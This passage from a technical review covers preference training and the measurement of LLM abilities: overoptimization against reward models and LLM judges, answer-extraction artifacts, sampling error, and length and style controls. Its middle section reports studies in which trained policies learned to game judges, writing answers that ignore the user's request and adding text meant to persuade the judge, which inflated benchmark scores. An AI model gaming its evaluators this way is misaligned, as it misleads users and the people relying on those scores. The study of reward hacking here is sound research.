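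Weight averaging gives up some of the reward to recover some of the lost ability, so the tradeoff remains. It works well when reward and ability change at different rates. For SimPO on Llama 3, a lower learning rate kept most of the chat gain without the math loss. Averaging the original and released weights might give a similar result, but nobody seems to have reported testing this. Averaging can also fail when the two models behave very differently, as it did when the merged A.X K1 model confused its two modes.

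### Whether extra training hides a tradeoff

Gains on judge-scored chat tasks do not appear to require losses in math. The preference stage of Nemotron-Cascade improved judge-scored results and also raised math and programming scores, with no checkable rewards in that stage to offset a loss. The eight runs by Bhaskar and colleagues also support this conclusion, as does Gemma 2, which kept its math score under SimPO.

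Whether objective scores fall seems to depend on the model's starting point and on what the reward model can detect. The NVIDIA models and those of Bhaskar and colleagues had just come out of SFT, which had left some of them rambling and others worse at math than before. Models in that state can improve on both kinds of task at once. Qwen3-32B had already been through reinforcement learning on hard math when its general training began, so it had less room to improve and more skill to lose. Preference rewards did the clearest damage where the reward model couldn't detect whether a response met the requirement, as with exact instructions, and a better reward model or suitable preference pairs seem to have prevented that damage.

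Lambert and colleagues' work on Tülu 3 is missing a simple experiment, in which the last training stage starts directly from the SFT model and uses the same math problems and number of steps. A MATH score well above the finished model's 67.3 would mean that the finished model still had some of the loss from DPO. A score of 67.3 or lower would mean that the last stage had fully reversed that loss.

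## Llama 3.1 8B trained against reasoning judges

Having a second, stronger judge score a model's answers throughout training can help show whether they keep improving or the model has begun to exploit the training judge. Judged scores from only before and after training can't show this. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), from Meta and Yale, used a second judge in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* to follow three small policies, including Llama 3.1 8B. When the training judge scored answers without reasoning first, the stronger judge's scores eventually fell, whatever the training judge's size. When the training judge reasoned first, both judges' scores usually kept rising, but the team read the answers and found that this wasn't real improvement. One of these policies reached 89.6% on a creative writing benchmark with answers that didn't do what the user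 had asked.

### The 2022 design

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the design because human ratings throughout training would have cost too much. They let a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project stand in for people. With its labels on about 100,000 pairs of answers, they trained smaller reward models, and then trained GPT-3 policies against those. The smaller model's score kept rising during training. The large model's score rose, peaked and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed the formula

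$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point, α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the gain wears off. The score peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1). For example, with made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the score peaks at 1.8 when *d* is about 4.5, and the gain is gone by the time *d* reaches about 12. Lowering β to 0.3 moves the peak to a *d* of about 10.3 and raises the peak score to 3.1. Gao and colleagues could use the same α for reward models of every size, so larger reward models did better because their β was smaller.

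The reward models in that 2022 study are very small by current standards and output only a number. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the study's formula also fits DPO-type training when GPT-4 win rates replace the large model's score, with half the error of a quadratic curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) names the 2022 study as its closest empirical predecessor, but notes that the earlier study gave no explicit law for the amount of preference data. Liu and colleagues use the 2022 study's design but don't fit its formula.

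### Training the judges and the policies

In the new experiment, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, replaced the large reward model. It scored answers from 0 to 9, mainly for how closely they followed the user's instruction, then for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy. Liu and colleagues used about 164,000 of its scores to fine-tune Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges.

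The non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

where *s* is gpt-oss-120b's score and *ŝ* the smaller judge's. Missing by one point costs about 0.01, and missing by three costs 0.11. In practice this stage mostly fixed malformed output, which dropped from 5–10% of judgments to less than 1%.

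The policies were the released chat models Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. Liu and colleagues trained them with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, three times the number used to train DeepSeek-R1 on preference rewards. The prompts came from the Tülu 3 preference data, excluding those used to train the judges. At intervals, both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b scored each policy's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

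### The score curves

Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges ended with a score of 9, the highest possible, from the judge they trained on. gpt-oss-120b's scores for the same policies rose at first but had fallen badly by the end, for all three policies and all four sizes of judge. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak, as larger reward models had in 2022, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent the fall.

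When Llama 3.1 8B was trained against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the scores it received from gpt-oss-120b kept rising. They rose slowly until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 steps, then much faster. Writing doesn't usually improve that abruptly, and Liu and colleagues took the jump as a sign that the policies had discovered a strategy. With the smallest reasoning judge, at 1.7B, scores eventually fell, but they peaked higher and fell less than with the 1.7B non-reasoning judge.

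### High scores for answers that didn't do the task

Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from the Llama policy trained against the 4B reasoning judge and found the same strategy in all of them. The answers didn't do what the user asked and added text designed to persuade a judge that this was the right response. In one published example, the policy answered a simple request for an essay this way, and gpt-oss-120b gave the answer the top score.

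The judging prompt already included a warning about answers written to win a high score, because similar answers had appeared in preliminary experiments. The team rewrote the prompt several times to target this particular strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The strategy also worked on a judge that had no part in the training. On Arena-Hard V2, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline's on 250 creative writing prompts and 500 hard, mostly technical prompts. Liu and colleagues tested this policy and a second Llama policy trained against an 8B reasoning judge that compares two answers at a time. When training the second policy, they rewarded each answer by the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. Each group of eight answers had 28 pairs to compare, and training took about six times as long as with a judge that scores answers individually.

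| Model | Creative writing, raw | Creative writing, style-controlled | Hard prompts, raw | Hard prompts, style-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 89.3 | 92.4 | 80.8 | 86.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pairwise reasoning judge | 99.2 | 90.8 | 97.2 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, single-score reasoning judge | 85.6 | 89.6 | 34.4 | 39.1 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 31.8 | 36.4 | 8.7 | 8.2 |

With style control, the pairwise policy scored 86.2% on hard prompts, statistically tied with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest reasoning models. A model almost nine times as large from the same Llama generation scored 8.2%. It is implausible that an 8-billion-parameter model is really as capable as o3, but someone who saw only the leaderboard might not know the model's size.

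Style control, which adjusts for features such as length and formatting, lowered the pairwise policy's score on hard prompts by 11 points, so those features had contributed to the score. But this policy won mainly by misleading GPT-4.1 about what the user had asked for, and style control doesn't adjust for that. The adjustment raised both of the other Llama policy's scores.

Transfer to GPT-4.1 varied by policy and prompt type. The Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 policies did not reach comparable scores on Arena-Hard V2, and the single-score Llama policy did much better on creative writing than on hard prompts. Liu and colleagues suspect that the Qwen policies scored lower because of their starting models, but they didn't test this.

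### What agreement with the reference failed to predict

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 738 answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table compares these figures with the results of training policies against the judges.

| Judge | Agreement | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the policies |
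|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell late in training |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell late in training |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Fell late in training |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Fell late in training |
| 8B, reasoning, medium effort | 86.0 | Mixed, best with Qwen2.5 |
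| 8B, reasoning, low effort | 79.9 | Fell late in training |

The 14B non-reasoning judge and the 8B reasoning judge differed by only 1.5 points in agreement, yet training against them ended differently. The two 4B reasoning judges were even closer, and the judge with the highest agreement was one of those that failed. These results are less surprising given that the 738 answers used to measure agreement came from the same dataset as the judges' training examples, and none were written by a policy trained against these judges. A policy's answers look very different after several hundred steps of training.

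Rubrics were one attempt to give a non-reasoning judge the benefits of reasoning. gpt-oss-120b wrote a list of criteria for each instruction, and the 14B judge was given the list both during training and when scoring the policies. The rubrics raised an untrained 14B judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, but policies trained against the fine-tuned judge with rubrics still overoptimized. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same kind of overoptimization with rubric rewards and a stronger judge from a different model family. On ResearchQA, scores from the stronger judge fell 22 points from their peak while scores from the training judge kept improving. A judge that was too generous by a fixed amount couldn't produce that drop.

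A KL penalty didn't help either. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B against the 14B non-reasoning judge with four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and saw similar overoptimization with all of them. Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting point, the large model's score was no higher with the penalty than without it.

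Policies trained against the low-effort judge earned high rewards sooner and overoptimized more than those trained against the medium- and high-effort judges. The low-effort judge wrote 43 tokens of reasoning on average, the medium-effort judge 200 and the high-effort judge 982. The low-effort judge also had less training data, 125,000 examples compared with about 165,000 for the others, so effort may not account for the whole difference.

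Liu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning judge needs access to the reasoning of the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, to be effective. "Effective" here means producing policies that gpt-oss-120b rates highly, and at least some of those policies had learned to deceive it. The more likely explanation seems to be that a judge that imitates gpt-oss-120b's reasoning also picks up its weaknesses, so whatever fools the small judge fools the large one too. The non-reasoning judges would then have had different weaknesses from the reference judge, which would explain why it could expose policies that exploited them. The success against GPT-4.1 suggests that some of gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses are common among LLM judges.

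A gap between the two judges' scores is therefore good evidence of exploitation, but the absence of a gap is weak evidence against it.

### A later study with the opposite ranking

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, ran a similar comparison on creative writing and got the opposite result. Their reference was a 32B Qwen3 model, trained on pairs of Reddit stories ranked by votes, that picks the better of two stories without reasoning. At every size, the smaller judges that reasoned agreed with the reference more often on a fixed test than those that didn't. But when policies were trained with these judges through repeated rounds of DPO on fresh answers, the judges that didn't reason produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight comparisons. The average lead at the peak was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about two comparisons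 in three.

The two studies' results may be consistent. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with reinforcement learning on the reference's verdicts alone, and judges trained without the reference's reasoning also did badly in Liu and colleagues' experiment. In both cases, the reference favored policies trained by the judges most like itself. Raychev and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but did not test it. When they had a larger Qwen3 model compare the best stories from two of the settings, the policies trained without reasoning won 42 of 80 comparisons, close to even.

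Highly rated stories could also be repetitive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the non-reasoning judge's best policy began with the same line. The main runs lasted only about 460 steps, so they may have ended before a strategy like Llama's could appear.

### Checks against an answer key

The main experiments and appendix of Liu and colleagues' paper include no task with an answer key. Arena-Hard V2 has some math questions, but GPT-4.1 grades them. The results establish judge exploitation more clearly than any other case so far, but they can't show whether the policies also lost math ability or knowledge. If the Llama policy treated math problems as it treated essay requests, it would score close to zero on GSM8K. That score would reflect a real loss for users, but the model might still be able to solve the problems.

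Two later studies used GSM8K to supply the missing check, with other models. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 4B with DPO on its own verdicts about which answers were correct. To keep accuracy low, Zhou had the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. Over two rounds, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. The gap between the two is

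$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\,f - a\,m$$

where *a* is accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and *m* the share of right answers it rejects. With *a* at 0.20, *f* at 0.91 and *m* at 0.04, the gap is 0.72, close to the measured 0.74. It can never exceed 1 − *a*, so a model that is already right 95% of the time leaves at most five points to exploit. When the models could reason before answering, with accuracy of 76% to 88%, the gap was only 9 to 13 points. Rewarding correct answers instead of accepted ones raised accuracy by three points and barely changed the gap, so the inflation came from the judge's reward, not from DPO as such.

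In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO against separate, fixed judges. The judges received each problem and the model's solution but not the correct answer.

| Source of reward | Policy | Accuracy, start → step 150 (%) | Answers the judge accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33 → 2 | 62 → 100 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33 → 9 | 68 → 100 |
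| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33 → 33 | 47 → 58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61 → 61 | 66 → 78 |
| Answer key | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61 → 65 | — |

The judges here graded arithmetic itself, whereas exploiting a judge's taste in essays need not affect arithmetic. By the end of training, weak judges accepted nearly every answer, and accuracy fell sharply. Training against the strongest judge kept accuracy steady, while training against the answer key raised the larger policy's accuracy by about five points on a bigger test of 500 problems. Errors by the marking script explain little of this. Wang checked 300 answers that a judge had accepted and the script had marked wrong, and found that the script had misread only 5.7% of them.

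In this experiment, judges that were better at telling right solutions from wrong ones on a fixed test at the start ended up less deeply fooled, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across 12 pairings of judge and policy. The test was probably more useful here than in the comparison by Liu and colleagues because Wang's judges varied far more in quality than most of theirs. Such a test is more useful for ruling out a bad judge than for choosing between two good ones.

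Using several judges as the reference reduces dependence on any one model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a criterion as met only if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all agree, but still treats the panel as a stronger reference rather than the truth. Zhou's results support that caution. Even when all three judges had to agree, a panel of smaller models from different families accepted 44% of the policy's wrong answers before this training and 55% after it.

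Zhou had more success making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was grading, which cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to about 1%. That works for math, where a program can compare two numbers. The Arena-Hard V2 instructions already require GPT-4.1 to write its own answer first on hard prompts, but the pairwise policy still scored 86.2%. GPT-4.1 reads the policy's text before writing anything, and in the published example its own answer followed the misleading text.

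## Losses that depend on how answers are extracted and scored

A test with an answer key doesn't need a judge, but a script still has to find the model's answer in the text and compare it with the key, which can introduce measurement artifacts. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the Llama 3 model released with SimPO lost about half a point of accuracy under one evaluation procedure and 6.8 points under another.

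### From a model's text to its score

The tester first turns each question into a prompt, which for a chat model usually means applying a chat template. Mistakes at this stage can be hard to see. One update to Llama 3's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, occasionally inserted two copies of the marker that opens a prompt, which could change a model's scores.

The prompt may also contain worked examples, which show the model what a finished answer looks like, and their order can affect accuracy. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave Qwen3-8B the same five examples in five different orders. Its accuracy on the same 1,000 MMLU questions ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%.

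The model then writes until it stops or reaches a length limit. With a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B solved 51.6% of GSM8K's grade-school math problems, and the limit cut off 59% of its answers. With 1,024 tokens, it solved 93.2%. Preference training often makes answers longer, so a limit that was just long enough before training could make the model seem worse at math afterwards. The software that runs the model can also change the score. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues in which changing only that software moved one reasoning model's GSM8K accuracy by 16.6 points.

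Next, a script extracts the final answer. Verma saved one set of Qwen3-8B's answers to GSM8K and scored it under three rules.

| Extraction rule | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Last number in the text | 90.4 |
| Number after a marker of four hash signs | 87.9 |
| Number after a phrase such as "the answer is", or after a final equals sign | 54.6 |

The third rule often extracted a number from the middle of the worked solution. Since the text was identical each time, none of the 36-point gap comes from the model.

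Multiple-choice tests offer a way to skip extraction. The tester can look at the probability that the model gives each option's letter and take the highest:

$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_{k \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \pi_\theta(k \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, with the question and its options. Suppose, for illustration, that B is correct and the model gives B a probability of 4%, each other letter 1%, and the word "The" 90%. The model is scored as correct because B is the most probable letter, although in a conversation it would almost certainly begin with "The" and might go on to argue for C. Likelihood scoring therefore misses most changes in how a model writes. It is useful for checking whether a model has kept its knowledge after training, but is a poor guide to what users will see.

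The scoring method can badly distort a model's measured accuracy. Verma scored a Qwen3-14B model on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways. Two kinds of written answer and a conventional likelihood test gave scores between 75.2% and 77.2%. The fourth method, which applied a chat template and required the answer letter to be the next token, gave 21.1%, no better than guessing. A similar comparison produced a gap of 12.6 points on Llama 3.1 8B but only 1.6 on Mistral 7B, so no fixed correction would work for every model.

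### Two MMLU results for one checkpoint

Meng and colleagues report the two MMLU results for the SimPO model in separate tables and do not state that they tested the same checkpoint. They almost certainly did, because both sets of results give the same length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (53.7) and the same learning rate (1e-6). GSM8K results are also available under both procedures.

| Test | Worked examples | How the model answers | Before SimPO (%) | After SimPO (%) | Change |
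|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Five | Likelihood of each option | 67.06 | 66.51 | −0.55 |
| MMLU | None | Written, in JSON | 61.7 | 54.9 | −6.8 |
| GSM8K | Five | Written | 68.69 | 55.65 | −13.0 |
| GSM8K | None | Written, in JSON | 78.5 | 57.4 | −21.1 |

The results with five examples follow the Open LLM Leaderboard's procedure. The others come from WildEval's *ZeroEval*, which prompts the model to give its reasoning and answer in JSON. The questions also differ, because ZeroEval uses MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU. The original model's score of 61.7 matches the 61.66 that the notes *Evaluate reward models on multi choice benchmarks* list for it on MMLU-Redux, also with JSON output.

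The half-point loss suggests that the model still had nearly all the knowledge MMLU tests. Chance alone could produce a difference of that size on about 14,000 questions. But the model didn't have to write anything, so the result doesn't show that it could still find the right option by reasoning.

The 6.8-point loss is harder to interpret because the model may have reasoned less well, or it may have chosen the right option but returned JSON that the script couldn't read. Worked examples might have prevented either problem. Truncation is an unlikely cause, since ZeroEval's default length limit is 4,096 tokens, many times the length of a typical answer. The test procedure can't be the whole explanation either, because the same test showed no loss when SimPO used half the learning rate. The larger updates changed the model, even if they only affected how reliably it produced JSON.

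Some evidence supports the JSON explanation. According to a summary of the notes that Meng and colleagues published with their code, the Llama 3 models from this version of the training may struggle with structured output. The summary attributes this to the starting model combined with the training settings.

A rough estimate assumes that, if every answer had been readable, the ZeroEval scores would have fallen by the same proportion as the five-example scores. MMLU would then have gone from 61.7 to 61.2, and GSM8K from 78.5 to 63.6. The actual scores, 54.9 and 57.4, are each about 10% lower than that. A script that failed to read one answer in ten on both tests would produce both results. The match may be a coincidence, and weaker reasoning without examples could have a similar effect. Meng and colleagues don't report how many answers the script failed to read, which would help most in testing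 this explanation.

Even on these assumptions, the GSM8K score on ZeroEval would have dropped by 15 points without any JSON errors. It also dropped by 13 points in the five-example test, which didn't require JSON. Bad JSON might therefore account for nearly all of the MMLU loss but only about a third of the math loss. The rest of the math loss could still include measurement error, because both GSM8K procedures rely on a script to find the final number. Still, the four results together look most like those of a model that kept its knowledge but became worse at working through problems in writing, much as Joshi and colleagues found after SFT.

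### The same models under strict and flexible rules

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, shows the effect of answer extraction more clearly by scoring preference-trained models under two rules. Li trained Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using one code base and varying the training method. The preference pairs came from the models' own answers to GSM8K's training problems, and Li did not test chat skills. The results are therefore evidence about how to measure math ability, not about how AI feedback affects it.

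Li used the *LM Evaluation Harness*, a widely used testing program that lets the user change the prompt format, the extraction rule and the scorer. For GSM8K, its strict rule accepts a number only in the expected format, while its flexible rule takes the last number in the text.

| Model | GSM8K, strict (%) | GSM8K, flexible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, before Li's training | 10.7 | 62.9 |
| 3B, SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 |
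| 3B, DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 |
| 3B, SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 |
| 7B, SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| 7B, DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| 7B, IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| 7B, KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| 7B, SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |

SFT and DPO raised the 3B model's accuracy by about 7 and 6 points under the strict rule, but lowered it by about 19 and 20 points under the flexible rule. The loss is the more believable result. Before training, 62.9% of answers were correct under the flexible rule. After DPO, at most 59.4% could have been correct under at least one of the two rules, even if no answer was correct under both. After SFT, the maximum was 62.3%, also slightly below the flexible score before training. The trained models had apparently learned to present the answer as the strict rule requires while getting fewer problems right.

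The rule also changes which method ranks first. Among the five methods that learn from fixed examples, SimPO came last at 1.5B, with 38.7% compared with 54.4% for SFT, and first at 7B, with 85.8%. Li attributes this reversal mainly to model size and partly to formatting. SimPO is last at 1.5B under both rules, but at 7B it ranks fourth under the flexible rule.

SimPO's strict score at 7B is 4.9 points higher than its flexible score, probably because the model kept writing after it gave its answer, so that the last number in the text was a different one. Li interprets the higher strict score as a sign of exceptionally good formatting, which seems doubtful because both rules pick the same number when a response ends with a properly formatted answer.

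SimPO's poor results on the smaller models may also come from its settings. Li used a β of 0.1 and a margin γ of 0.5, whereas Meng and colleagues recommended a β of 2.0 to 2.5. The loss pushes the model hardest until the preferred answer's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected answer's by γ/β. With Li's settings, γ/β is 5, which means the preferred tokens must be about 150 times as likely on average. In Meng and colleagues' first Llama 3 Instruct run, it was 0.56, or less than twice as likely. Because Li's target is so hard to reach, the loss keeps pushing hard on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

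Differences between methods also depended on the test. Li compared five methods at 1.5B on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. The best and worst were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K and 0.54 points apart on MATH. Li concludes that the choice of method matters mostly when answer format largely determines the score. But for the 1.5B models with both strict and flexible scores, the two differ by less than 1.5 points, so extraction explains little of the 19-point spread. Some methods may have taught GSM8K's kind of problem better than others, with little of that advantage carrying over to MATH. The ranking on MATH is uninformative because the spread is smaller than the standard error of a single score, about 0.6 points.

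### The sampling error of a GSM8K score

A test contains only a sample of the problems it could have asked, so part of any score is luck. The formula used for Qwen3-32B's AIME scores also gives the standard error of a GSM8K score, with the 1,319 test problems in place of the 1,920 attempts. At the original Llama 3's accuracy of 78.5%, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.785 \times 0.215}{1319}} \approx 0.011$$

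or 1.1 points. For the difference between two scores, square both standard errors, add them and take the square root. Multiplying the result by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin.

| GSM8K before → after SimPO | Loss | Standard error of the difference | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78.5 → 77.0 (half the released model's learning rate) | 1.5 | 1.6 | ±3.2 |
| 78.5 → 57.4 (released model) | 21.1 | 1.8 | ±3.5 |

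A loss of 1.5 points is less than one standard error, so it isn't evidence of harm. The 21-point loss is about 12 standard errors, which is too large to be explained by chance in which problems were sampled.

This calculation treats the two scores as if they came from different problems. Both models answered the same ones, so a comparison problem by problem would be more precise. The 1.5-point loss is a net loss of about 20 problems. If the first model solved *b* problems that the second missed, and the second solved *c* that the first missed, the standard error of the net loss is roughly

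$$\sqrt{b+c}$$

problems. A net loss of 20 passes the 95% test only when *b* + *c* is no more than about 100. If SimPO turned 60 right answers wrong and 40 wrong answers right, the loss would just pass. With 120 and 100 it would be well within the noise. The published totals don't show which happened.

Scores also vary randomly between training runs. Li found a standard deviation of 2.3 points on GSM8K across five DPO runs on the 1.5B model, and 0.6 points in a later set of three runs. Earlier, a bug in the training code had hidden this variation by giving supposedly different runs the same data in the same order, so most of them scored identically. Most of the losses reported in this literature come from one training run per setting, so a change of a point or two is weak evidence about the method, even on a very large test.

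None of these formulas can detect a bad extraction rule. If a script misses 10% of a model's correct answers, adding more problems makes the score more precise, but it will still be too low.

### When a formatting failure is a real loss

A person reading a math solution doesn't need a special marker on the final number, but a program that expects JSON may be unable to use a correct answer in the wrong format. If the released SimPO model does produce broken JSON, its ZeroEval loss shouldn't be described as lost knowledge, and it matters much more to a developer who builds software on the model than to someone who chats with it.

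*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts answers that its script can't extract as wrong, because such failures partly reflect a model's ability to follow instructions. To check whether this had distorted the Korean results, the researchers improved the extraction rule and rescored every response. Afterwards, the failure rate was below 15% for every model. The responses that still failed had no valid final answer. Some contained irrelevant explanations, and others repeated the answer choices. The researchers concluded that extraction was probably not the main reason why models ranked differently in Korean and English.

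Other failures come from the scoring script. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared pattern-matching scripts with synthetic labels of correctness for 36 models. The scripts substantially understated the accuracy of many models and changed their ranking. Even Google's Gemma 3 models, which usually followed the required format on questions about a given text, lost points because their answers were often too wordy to match the answer key. Preference training that makes a model wordier could cause similar losses, even though a human reader would mark many of those answers correct.

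One remedy is to have a language model compare each answer with the key. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) chose this over pattern matching for its own tests. To check the choice, it measured how well each method agreed with a person's marking of 1,200 answers from three models on MMLU, GSM8K and two harder tests. This brings a language model back into the grading, but only to decide whether two answers match. That task is much narrower than judging which of two essays is better, and a person can check the result quickly.

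Nobody seems to have published a re-scoring of this kind for the released SimPO model. In Li's comparison, which comes closest, the flexible rule made the losses larger.

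## Controls for length and style, and tests that separate the explanations

Rescoring saved answers can expose a faulty extraction rule in a test with an answer key. Judge-scored tests have no key, so benchmark developers often estimate how much of a model's win rate comes from longer or more heavily formatted answers, and subtract that part. This takes little work because it uses existing verdicts, but it can remove real improvements and miss biases that nobody thought to list. Experiments that change the answers or the judge give stronger evidence.

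### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 is easy to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, it won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers. When they asked for as much detail as possible, it won 64.3%. Controlling for length narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%.

The length-controlled (LC) win rate comes from a logistic regression with three terms:

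$$P(\text{judge prefers } m) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

Here *m* is the tested model, *b* the baseline, ℓ the length of each answer, and *s* the standard deviation of the difference in length. The model term is the tested model's general lead over the baseline. In the length term, φ<sub>m</sub> measures how strongly the verdicts on this model depend on length, and the tanh function levels off, so a very long answer has little more effect than a long one. The instruction term accounts for differences in how hard the instructions are for the baseline. Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulties γ<sub>x</sub> once, from all models together, and fit the remaining weights separately for each model, so adding a new model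 doesn't change the older scores.

If the two answers have the same length, the length term is zero. The LC win rate drops that term and averages the remaining prediction over all instructions:

$$\text{LC win rate} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

Suppose a model is slightly weaker than the baseline but writes longer answers. In this made-up example, the model term is −0.4 and φ<sub>m</sub> is 0.8.

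| Instruction | Extra length (standard deviations) | Length term | Instruction term | Win probability | With the length term at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty | 1 | 0.61 | 0 | 55% | 40% |
| Hard for the baseline | 2 | 0.77 | 0.6 | 73% | 55% |

Removing the length term lowers the model's win rate over these two instructions from 64% to 48%, so the model narrowly loses instead of clearly winning.

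Similar changes occurred on the real leaderboard. A Mistral model trained with DPO on PairRM's labels dropped from 34.9 to 30.0; its answers averaged 2,616 characters. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about half as long, rose from 29.0 to 40.4 and overtook it. The models that fell furthest in rank were open models that had been through preference training. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with those models having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

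Length control also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, an increase just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). The votes had no adjustment for length, so the high correlation shows that the adjusted judge ranks models much as people do, but it doesn't show that the judge ignores length.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

The research group LMSYS, which then ran Chatbot Arena, applied the same idea to the votes in August 2024. The site already used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn votes into a rating β for each model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added a term for style:

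$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \mathbf{c}^{\top}\mathbf{z}\big), \qquad z_k = \mathrm{normalize}\!\left(\frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}\right)$$

The four features *f<sub>k</sub>* are an answer's length in tokens and its numbers of markdown headers, lists and bold elements. Dividing by the sum makes each difference proportional to the two answers' total. Before normalization, 20 extra tokens count for 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520. The regression estimates the ratings and the style weights **c** together, so a model's rating reflects the wins that style doesn't predict.

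Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, while lists, headers and bold text had weights of 0.019 to 0.031. If the normalization expresses each feature in standard deviations, an answer one standard deviation longer would win 56% of votes between equally strong models. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, probably because longer answers tend to have more lists.

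Some ranks changed considerably.

| Model | Rank, all prompts | With style control | Rank, hard prompts | With style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

AlpacaEval fits a separate length weight for each model, whereas Chatbot Arena uses one weight for all models. A shared weight penalizes a model whose long answers are informative as much as one that pads its answers.

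Arena (formerly LMArena), the company that took over the site, still uses style control and publishes its ranking code, which includes the style terms. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard went back to the ordinary formula in August 2025 because style had different effects there, which implies that style control had become the default elsewhere. The changelog also records two more terms, added in May 2026 for votes from a new kind of comparison that begins in the middle of a conversation. One corrects for voters' preference for the answer on the left, and the other for the advantage a model has when the earlier replies came from a model made by the same company. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also controls for loading time.

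Arena-Hard V2 offers style control for an LLM judge's verdicts, but readers can't tell from the benchmark's name whether a paper used style control. Some testing software also can't apply it. According to the documentation for EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, its version of the original Arena-Hard doesn't support style-controlled win rates.

### When the adjustment removes real quality

Length and quality often have a common cause. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps can make an answer both longer and better. If preference training teaches a model to explain its reasoning, and people find the explanations useful, the regression may subtract part of that improvement as a length effect.

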